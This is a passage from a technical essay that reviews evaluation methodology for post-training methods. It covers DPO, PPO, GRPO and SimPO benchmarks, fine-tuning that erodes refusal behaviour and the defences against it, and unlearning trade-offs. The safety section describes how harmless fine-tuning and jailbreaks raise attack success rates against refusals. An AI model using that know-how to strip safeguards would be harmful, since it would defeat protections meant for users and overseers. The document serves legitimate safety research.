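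*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark, ranked DPO above PPO. It compared about 17 algorithms on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a learned reward model, summarizing them with a rule-based reward, and answering prompts helpfully and harmlessly. For each algorithm, the researchers tried every combination of three learning rates, three penalties for drifting from the original model, and three values of one hyperparameter specific to the algorithm. They chose these hyperparameters after consulting the algorithms' inventors.

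They picked the best runs by reward and overlap with reference texts, then had a larger model compare 200 responses from each selected run with those of the original fine-tuned model. These are some of the resulting win rates, in percent.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
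| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older method that raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward, without clipping. The version with a baseline subtracts the expected reward first. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the leading group. IPO's place there is doubtful, since it barely beat the original model on the second task. With 200 prompts, sampling error is about 3.4 points per win rate, before counting the judge's mistakes, so the order within the group is weak evidence of which method is better.

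Giving each algorithm the same 27 configurations is much fairer than using settings from earlier papers, but the grid was too narrow. Its learning rates were 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001. The table of best settings gives 48 learning rates for 16 of the algorithms, and 33 of them are the lowest value. If the learning rate made no difference, only about a third would be. DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best at the lowest rate on every task. They might have scored higher at an even lower rate, and so might the algorithms that lost.

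Nine of the other best learning rates are 0.0000005, which isn't in the stated grid, so some algorithms seem to have had a finer or different search. Testing 18 algorithms on three tasks with 27 configurations each would take 1,458 runs, but the paper reports more than 3,500. Repeated runs or extra values could explain the difference, but readers can't tell whether every algorithm got an equal share of them.

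The third hyperparameter tuned for PPO was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated responses are. The grid covered 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, all above the 0.7 that Ivison and colleagues had used. The search also left out PPO's clipping range, value model and batch size, as well as the moving reference model that Xu and colleagues found important. PPO's low rank therefore shows how it performs with a small search over three hyperparameters, and doesn't refute the earlier evidence that a more carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO.

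The versions of DPO also differed. Xu and colleagues mainly used fixed preference data, while Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training. Spangher and colleagues found that the best value of DPO's own hyperparameter, which they call β, was zero on two tasks. Setting β to zero in the DPO loss given above would make the loss constant and prevent learning, so their β must refer to some other penalty.

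### One learning rate for every method

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) instead used mostly shared settings. The study implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, in about 240 runs. Every method used a learning rate of 0.000001. DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad) all used β = 0.1.

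The table shows accuracy in percent. Strict scoring requires the answer in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts answers in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
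| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO, a form of GRPO | 58.0 | – | – | – |

Among the five methods trained on fixed data, SimPO was worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings on small models don't predict rankings on larger ones, and recommends SimPO for models with at least 7 billion parameters trained with LoRA.

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference methods, using five seeds for each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss has an effect of about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

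The experiment was too small to support that estimate. The standard deviation of DPO's score across seeds was 2.3 points. By the earlier rule of thumb, a comparison with five seeds per method can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, or nearly 6 with Li's stricter threshold. The two best alternatives, ORPO and DPOP, beat DPO by 4.1 and 3.9 points, so they may well be better. It is also unclear what the spread across seeds measures, because a software bug made many runs ignore the seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final loss was exactly the same for every seed, yet accuracy varied for all 20.

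Li defends not tuning the variants by saying that each used its published default hyperparameters, as a typical practitioner would. But Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas *SimPO* used a β at least 20 times as high.

These settings differ greatly in the ratio γ/β, which is the gap in average log-probability per token at which a pair meets SimPO's target margin. In the ranges *SimPO* searched, the ratio lies between 0.12 and 0.8, so the preferred response's tokens must be about 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely as the rejected one's, on a geometric average. In Li's settings the ratio is 5, which raises the required factor to about 150, a target few pairs will ever reach.

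The settings also change which pairs training concentrates on. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO pushes a pair apart about 94% less strongly when its gap is 2 than when it is zero. With Li's settings the push is only 8% weaker, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that are already well separated. This probably harms the model and could explain why SimPO left the 3-billion-parameter model worse than before training, but nobody has tested this directly. Li's experiment shows that SimPO performs badly with DPO's β, but gives little evidence about how it performs with settings that suit it.

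The same caution applies to CISPO, a relative of GRPO that scored 0.15% and 5.2% on the two smallest models. Its updates hit the clipping limit 73–85% of the time, and some of its measurements became undefined. Such a complete failure suggests a bug or a badly chosen setting, so it would be unfair to blame the algorithm.

To support claims about the methods beyond this recipe, Li would have to show that the methods perform best at similar hyperparameter values. The published search ranges for DPO and SimPO suggest that their best values differ.

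### Whether LoRA could explain the reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li's main comparison used full fine-tuning for models up to 3 billion parameters and LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter model, all at the same learning rate. The reversal could therefore come from smaller training steps and have little to do with model size. This is an inference, and Li argues against it.

LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In Li's setup, the layer's weights are W + 2BA, with a rank of 16. For a layer 4,096 wide, A commonly starts with random entries of typical size 0.009. AdamW's first step changes each entry of B by about η, so each weight of the layer changes by 2 times a sum of 16 terms of about ±0.009η, or roughly 0.07η. In full fine-tuning, each weight would change by about η, which is about 14 times as much. He and colleagues tested LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model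 at the same learning rate Li used, and it had barely begun to learn.

A low learning rate could explain why supervised fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points, since training would have barely begun. Smaller steps would also limit the damage from SimPO if its settings make it optimize too aggressively. But DPO and SimPO gained 8 and 10 points, so the learning rate was high enough for them to learn something. Supervised fine-tuning may also have gained little because the model could already solve most of the problems.

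Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. With LoRA, supervised fine-tuning scored 18.04%, DPO 16.00% and SimPO 6.90%, close to the results of full fine-tuning. Li reasons that LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal at 7 billion parameters.

Two of those three LoRA scores exactly match what full fine-tuning scored before Li fixed the seed bug, which was 18.04% with supervised fine-tuning (238 of 1,319 answers correct) and 6.90% with SimPO (91 correct). Two exact matches would be unlikely if LoRA and full fine-tuning had trained the models differently. The LoRA setting may not have taken effect in those runs, in which case the check is not evidence about LoRA.

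Supervised fine-tuning took about 330 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 12 minutes for the 3-billion-parameter model. The difference in size alone shouldn't make training take 27 times as long, so the 7-billion-parameter runs may also have used slower memory or more training steps.

The reversal also depends on how the answers are scored. With flexible scoring, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of the five methods. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the result. At 3 billion parameters, the strict scores mostly measure formatting, since the untrained model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring. Even with strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at 7 billion parameters, with effectively one run each, so the difference could be chance.

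A quick check would be to train SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters with better values of β. One run takes 14 minutes, so six values with three seeds each would take about four hours on one GPU. At 7 billion parameters, each method would need its own search over learning rates. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence doesn't support treating a model's large size as a reason to choose SimPO.

### Reasoning models tested under the same conditions

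Published results for reasoning models can differ because of how researchers run the models, as well as how they train them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that changing the sampling temperature could change a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware or top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, could change it by up to 8 points.

The study therefore retested published models on the same kind of machine with the same software. It tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model, then kept them fixed across six maths benchmarks. The study didn't retrain any of the models, so this per-method tuning of the test settings can't correct for unequal tuning during training.

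Several teams had used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had learned from the larger model's reasoning. The Open-RS models were originally reported to gain 10–15% on several benchmarks. When a later study retested them, the original distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Their standard deviations across ten sampling seeds ranged from 4.6 to 7.7 points, and the study found no significant improvement.

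DeepScaleR improved on the distilled model, scoring 37.0% versus 28.7% on AIME'24 and 30.3% versus 22.3% on AIME'25. The study calls it the only model in this group with robust gains. But FastCuRL was within about 3 points of DeepScaleR on all six benchmarks and ahead on three, so the difference between "robust" and "modest" gains is small.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Most of the reinforcement learning models in the study did not consistently beat the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on most benchmarks, including MATH500 (83.9% to 77.1%), but was behind on one.

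The study also found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from stronger models gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. This shows that existing supervised recipes were better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models trained on reasoning that the reinforcement learning models often lacked. Comparing the methods themselves would require matching the data and tuning budgets.

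### GRPO against a more heavily tuned baseline

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a supervised method, on matched prompts and gave the supervised method more hyperparameter tuning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates many answers to each problem, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. GRPO uses the same kind of checker, but the model also learns from wrong answers.

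Both methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on problems that apply a series of steps to a range of whole numbers. The three prompt sets were 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the model solved sometimes but not always. Each method ran with three seeds per set. Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses and success criteria before training.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning got 27 tuning runs, covering nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for each prompt set. GRPO used one recipe, mostly copied from an earlier paper on the same task. These are the accuracies on 300 test problems, in percent.

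| Prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

Only the last comparison was preregistered. In it, GRPO sampled 19,200 answers and rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, and in those both methods sampled 19,200. GRPO's lead is similar in all three comparisons, so the extra samples probably don't explain it.

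GRPO training also produces longer answers, and more of them hit the length limit and count as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from the other method counted as correct, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On harder problems, so many of GRPO's answers were cut off that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

GRPO won with the smaller tuning budget, which makes the result more convincing, and a search like LLMZero's might have increased its lead. But GRPO did benefit from some earlier tuning, because its recipe came from people who had already made it work on this kind of problem. The count of runs doesn't include their experiments.

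On the mixed prompts, GRPO did better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fewer tries and similar GPU time. GRPO's single recipe took 32 hours, and the nine configurations of rejection-sampling fine-tuning took 31, excluding the time spent sampling answers for them.

A larger concern is that the search may not have covered the right choices. It varied the learning rate and number of epochs, but the best configurations barely improved on the original model, which scored 67.3%. Easy problems dominated the training data because the method kept every correct answer. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have helped more than any learning rate in the sweep.

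Sampling fresh answers from the improving model also helped. With three rounds of sampling and training, rejection-sampling fine-tuning gained 3.2 points, closing about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This version had no hyperparameter search of its own, and the gain is close to the 2.3-point change that Chaudhry sometimes saw when testing the same model on a different machine. Earlier studies found that similar methods come close to GRPO when they sample new answers at every step. GRPO clearly beat this version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but a version with more varied data and more frequent sampling might close much of the gap.

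## Whether fine-tuning itself or its settings cause the loss of safety

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune these models on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that this fine-tuning weakens the refusals even when the data is harmless, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often.

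Many later papers treated this loss as a result of fine-tuning itself and proposed defences against it. But bad hyperparameters could also explain it. If so, a defence that beats plain fine-tuning at its usual settings may only be making up for a poor learning rate.

### Retuning plain fine-tuning

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether the settings cause the loss of safety by tuning them for standard fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples, starting from the settings of Qi and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of epochs (passes over the data) and gradient accumulation steps. Gradient accumulation combines the gradients of several batches before each update, so four steps with batches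 of 8 act much like one batch of 32. They gave more epochs to runs that learned more slowly.

Kim and colleagues measured safety mainly by the attack success rate, here the share of 520 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including their proposed defence based on weight averaging.

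| Training data | Method | MT-Bench | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Plain, usual settings | 4.46 | 15.96 |
| Dolly | Plain, tuned | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70 |
| Alpaca | Plain, usual settings | 4.98 | 18.46 |
| Alpaca | Plain, tuned | 4.67 | 8.08 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08 |

On Dolly, tuning the hyperparameters cut the number of harmful requests that succeeded from 83 to 24. Kim and colleagues think that large learning rates and small batches push the model out of a "safety basin", a region of parameter values where it still refuses such requests. When they added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level that only slightly reduced its usefulness.

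The choice of data also mattered. The attack success rate was 0% after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction collection, and 0.19% after training on 50,000. So harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals, even without a defence.

### How firm the fall to 5% is

Kim and colleagues measured the fall from 16% to 5% by keyword matching. They counted a response as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!". This method misclassifies harmful answers that contain a listed phrase as safe, and refusals that contain none as successful attacks. A language model also graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and its average for the Dolly models fell from 1.59 to 1.34, which supports the direction of the change but not its exact size.

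The evidence on whether the model stayed equally useful is mixed. MT-Bench scores rose on Dolly and fell on Alpaca, but the paper also gives two scores, 3.88 and 4.46, for what seems to be the same Dolly model. That difference is larger than either change from tuning. On complex but harmless prompts, the tuned Llama-2 model's score fell from 80.5 to 74.8, while Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 lost 8.6 and 5.2 points. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from the models becoming less helpful in general.

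Tuning the settings also helped much less against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. Llama-2 still failed on 48.9% of them with tuned settings, compared with 57.5% at the usual settings. A trained attacker might expose more failures than any fixed list of prompts.

### What the weight averaging adds

The defence proposed by Kim and colleagues needs no safety data. It keeps a running average of the weights during training,

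aₜ = m aₜ₋₁ + (1 − m)θₜ,

where θₜ are the current weights and m sets how much of the old average to keep. Kim and colleagues give m as 0.1 in their setup, but the 2.70% in the table matches their test with m = 0.25. At m = 0.4, attack success fell to 0%, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

The formula doesn't explain these results. If the average starts at the original weights, their share of it after t steps is mᵗ. With m = 0.25, that is less than one part in a million after ten steps, so the average is almost identical to the latest weights. The method that produced the results probably pulls the model back toward its original weights more strongly than the formula implies.

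Whatever the mechanism, Kim and colleagues' defence, averaging, beat a tuned baseline. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attack success rate was 63.5% with plain fine-tuning at the usual settings, 13.3% after tuning and 3.1% with averaging, and averaging also scored higher on harmless prompts. Averaging lowered the attack success rate by 60 points compared with the untuned baseline, but tuning alone lowered it by 50. On jailbreaks, averaging was slightly worse than tuning for this model. Kim and colleagues searched the plain method's settings at least as widely as those of their own defence, which is rare in this dispute.

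### Whether the task pulls against safety

Better settings might not be enough if learning the task itself weakens refusals. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the safety loss by about

−η s·g.

If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, s·g is negative and the safety loss rises. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves this rise about the same. Random noise in the gradients can also raise the safety loss, but its effect at each step is proportional to η², so the same change halves its total effect. A run with a lower learning rate and more steps that learns the task equally well should therefore be safer only if noise, rather than the conflict between gradients, causes most of the rise.

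Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found signs that fine-tuning conflicts with safety. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gradients for maths and code mostly pointed against the safety gradient, though the similarity stayed near zero and was sometimes positive. Attacks also succeeded more often after longer training on harmless data.

| Model and training data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
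|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral, maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Mistral, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |

The rise with epochs fits both explanations, because conflict and noise both add up over more steps. The number of epochs is also a setting. When Kim and colleagues trained for longer at a reduced learning rate, attack success fell from 15.6% to 8.6%.

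Zhang and colleagues' defence removes the conflicting part of each update. When s·g is negative, it finds the main directions of the safety gradient, usually about ten per block of weights, and subtracts the part of the task gradient that lies along them. One example of a refusal is enough to estimate these directions. After five epochs of maths training, the defended Llama model had an attack success rate of 0% and a maths accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 7.6% and 84.9% for plain fine-tuning. On code, the attack success rate was 0% with the defence and 28.5% with plain fine-tuning, and task scores were again almost equal.

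The defence and plain fine-tuning have similar task scores, but they weren't tuned equally. Zhang and colleagues tried several values for the number of directions to remove, but ran plain fine-tuning at only one learning rate, 0.00002, and one batch size, 64. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, tuning the settings removed between 56% and 79% of successful attacks by direct request. A similar cut would lower plain fine-tuning's 28.5% on code to between 6% and 13%, probably leaving the defence with a much smaller lead. This estimate is rough because the models, data and tests all differ.

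The defended Mistral model also became safer, with attack success falling from 23.6% before maths training to 1.8% after it. The method may therefore be teaching refusal as well as preserving it. The other measures of usefulness were exam-style tests, which wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Conflict or general drift

If conflict were the main cause, harmless examples with little conflict should do little damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked Alpaca examples by conflict using two published methods and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-ranked examples or on 100 random ones. They also tested two versions with extra safety training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

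| Starting model | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Fine-tuning on low-conflict data preserved more safety in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points, but still reduced it greatly. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects the size of the safety loss and that general drift in the weights is enough to cause it. That seems right for these settings, although the lowest-ranked examples may still conflict somewhat with safety.

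However, the learning rate was probably too high, because harmless training did so much damage in so few updates. With 100 examples, five epochs and a batch size of 20, each full fine-tuning run made only 25 updates. Yet in the main experiment, the success rate of attacks on the standard model rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The learning rate was 0.00005, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a rate so high that training diverges early, though they tested other models.

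Guo and colleagues present LoRA as a partial protection. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, LoRA left attack success at 2.4% and MMLU at 68.2%. But they ran every method at one fixed configuration, without searching for better settings for plain fine-tuning or LoRA. When Kim and colleagues compared LoRA with tuned full fine-tuning on Llama-2, attack success was 3.7% for LoRA and 4.6% for full fine-tuning, with similar scores on harmless prompts. Most of LoRA's 73-point advantage could therefore come from the baseline's settings. LoRA's protection also weakened with more data, and attack success reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

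The loss of safety was easy to reverse. After the 100-example runs, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with only 10 safety examples. For the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Apparently, the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a small change in the weights had been enough to make compliance more likely than refusal.

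### A theoretical trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approached the question mathematically. They study training that minimizes the task loss plus λ times a safety loss. They prove that the increase in task loss above its minimum is at most

λ Σₓ p(x) D(x),

where p(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data and D(x) measures how far the safe answers differ from those in the task data. The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. A larger λ raises this limit on task loss and lowers a similar limit on safety loss.

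These are upper limits, so they show how bad the trade-off can get but don't prove that one exists. If no prompt appears in both datasets, the limit on the extra task loss is zero for any λ. Harmless data contains no harmful requests, so the theorem allows a model to learn the task perfectly and stay safe. It also assumes that the model can represent all the desired answers and that training finds the exact optimum. The learning rate therefore doesn't affect the result, and we can't use the theorem to determine whether bad settings cause real losses of safety.

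Chen and colleagues' experiments do show a trade-off, but they measured it in loss rather than refusals. They treated Orca as the safety data and measured how much the loss on it rose after LoRA training on other data. They varied λ at a single learning rate of 0.00001, so they didn't tune plain fine-tuning either. They also analysed training that limits how far the weights can move, and proved that the rise in safety loss is then at most proportional to the distance allowed. This fits the view that gentler training is safer.

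The evidence suggests that fine-tuning settings cause much of the loss of safety in standard tests, and that the training data strongly affects how much safety a model can lose. Some conflict between task performance and safety probably remains after the settings are tuned. To measure it, researchers would need to tune the settings of plain fine-tuning on the models and tasks that Zhang and colleagues used.

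### Comparing defences at equal task performance

Weakening training in any way tends to preserve refusals. Skipping it altogether would preserve them perfectly, but the model would learn nothing. A safety score therefore means little without the task score, and researchers should compare a defence against safety loss with plain fine-tuning, with its settings chosen to reach the same task performance.

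Suppose a lab tests two defences, X and Y, and runs plain fine-tuning at three learning rates. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Task accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 1 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.000005 | 62 | 3 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.00001 | 68 | 6 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.00002 | 70 | 16 |
| Defence X | 66 | 5 |
| Defence Y | 69 | 4 |

If 0.00002 is the usual learning rate, a paper could report that X cuts attack success by 11 points and Y by 12. Linear interpolation between the plain runs suggests that plain fine-tuning would have an attack success rate of about 5% at X's accuracy of 66% and about 11% at Y's 69%. At equal accuracy, X therefore does no better than plain fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, while Y lowers attack success by about 7 points.

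To make this comparison, researchers can match the tuning budgets, set a minimum task score in advance, and, from each method's configurations that reach the minimum, pick the one with the lowest attack success rate. As with any configuration chosen by tuning, the reported scores should come from new runs. The task score should measure what the training was meant to teach, and a separate test should count refusals of harmless requests. Unlearning methods need a similar comparison, because they too can score well by damaging the model.

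Rival defences also need tuning for each task. Many minimize a weighted sum of task loss and safety loss, and Zhang and colleagues found that the range of good weights differed greatly between tasks. For some tasks the ranges barely overlapped, so a weight copied from another task can make a good defence look bad.

### How far safety scores move by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary between training runs that differ in no important way. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on either Dolly or an equally large sample of Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

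Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so the finding doesn't depend on a particular random seed. But Fraser and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so they can't say how much of the harm better settings would have prevented.

The size of the increase was much less stable. In the most extreme case, the Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. A range of 9 points across five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a 5-point difference between two defences would take about 10 seeds per defence. Most other cases varied less, so fewer seeds would often be enough.

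Small changes in testing also affected the scores. When a fine-tuned model sampled its answers at random, its results differed between repeated tests, and they generally varied more than the original model's. One model refused a request for racist insults in one test and complied in another. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

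The source of the answers in the training data had a larger effect. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than when trained on the original answers, and only slightly more harmful than before fine-tuning. Researchers who use the same questions and settings can therefore reach different conclusions about safety if their training answers come from different sources.

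This variation matters most for small differences between methods. The fall from 16% to 5% that Kim and colleagues report is probably too large to be due to chance, even though they don't report variation across seeds. On the same model and data, their averaging method beats tuned fine-tuning by only 1.9 points, or 10 requests out of 520, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues give attack success rates of 27.0% and 21.8% in different tables for what appears to be the same plain fine-tuning of Qwen on code. That gap is larger than many of the differences between defences in their study.

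## Unlearning methods and the choice of what to tune for

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as private facts, copyrighted text or hazardous biology. Researchers supply a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The ideal result is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Retraining a large model from scratch takes too much compute, so researchers use methods that need less compute and, on small artificial tasks, compare the results with a retrained model.

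### How three methods balance forgetting and retention

Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. It minimizes

−L_forget + αL_retain,

where each L is an average loss and a larger α protects retained knowledge more. L_forget has no upper limit, so training can always make the forgotten answers less likely, even after the model has stopped giving them.

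NPO (negative preference optimization) adapts DPO to data with only rejected responses. It replaces −L_forget with

−(2/β) log σ(−β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]),

where π_ref is the model before unlearning. At first this pushes an answer's probability down as hard as gradient difference does, but the push fades as the answer becomes less likely. Once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 20, the push is 54% of its original strength with β = 0.05 and under 0.01% with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore makes forgetting stop sooner. NPO usually keeps the retain term and its weight α.

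RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations at one chosen layer. It pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a fixed random vector, scaled by a constant c, and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. The balance between forgetting and retaining depends on c, the layer and the weight of the retain term.

For all three methods, a higher learning rate or longer training usually means more forgetting and more damage to other knowledge.

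### Why equal runs are not enough

Unlearning has two goals, removing specific knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities, so researchers must decide how much lost ability they will accept for a given amount of forgetting. When training has only one goal, they can simply choose the configuration with the highest score. In unlearning, the accepted tradeoff determines which configuration wins for each method, and it can change which method wins even if every method gets the same number of runs.

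In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned all the answers and tried to make it forget 20 of the authors. They state that each method got 27 tuning runs. The ranges they list give 27 combinations for five methods, including NPO and RMU, but 24 for SimNPO and 20 each for gradient difference and one other method. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the reference model, much as SimPO does with DPO.

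Dorna and colleagues picked each method's configuration using the harmonic mean of a forgetting score f and a utility score u, 2fu/(f + u), which is low if either score is low. The forgetting score combines four measures of how well the model can still produce the answers it was meant to forget, and it is higher when the model reproduces less of them.

The main ranking adds a third score, for privacy. This score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. It is high when the attacks give similar results on the unlearned model and on a retrained model. A model that assigns unnaturally low probability to the forgotten answers scores badly, because this also reveals that it was trained to forget them.

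| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Removing privacy from the combined score moves gradient difference from last to first among the eight methods and SimNPO from first to sixth. The trained models are the same in both rankings, so the difference comes entirely from how the scores are combined.

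Applying the two-part formula to the retrained model's forgetting and utility scores gives 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58, the three-part value, in both rankings.) Six of the eight methods score higher than 0.47. A model that never saw the 20 authors can still guess parts of the answers, so its forgetting score is only 0.31, and a method can beat it by suppressing even those guesses. Tuning for the two-part score therefore means tuning for more forgetting than the ideal model shows.

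This also makes gradient difference's last place hard to interpret. Dorna and colleagues picked its configuration by the two-part score and then ranked it by the three-part score. A gentler configuration among the same 20 might have had a much better privacy score. They left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. That is a good reason, but their main ranking therefore includes a privacy score that no method was tuned for.

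### How to read a trade-off frontier

Researchers can avoid picking a single configuration by reporting each method's trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. They plot every configuration by forgetting and utility, then drop any that another configuration from the same method matches or beats on both. The rest form the frontier.

In this invented example, forgetting is the percentage of the way from the original model to the target, and utility is the percentage of the original ability that remains.

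| Configuration | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 99 |
| A2 | 60 | 85 |
| A3 | 70 | 90 |
| A4 | 95 | 60 |
| B1 | 40 | 93 |
| B2 | 70 | 88 |
| B3 | 95 | 80 |

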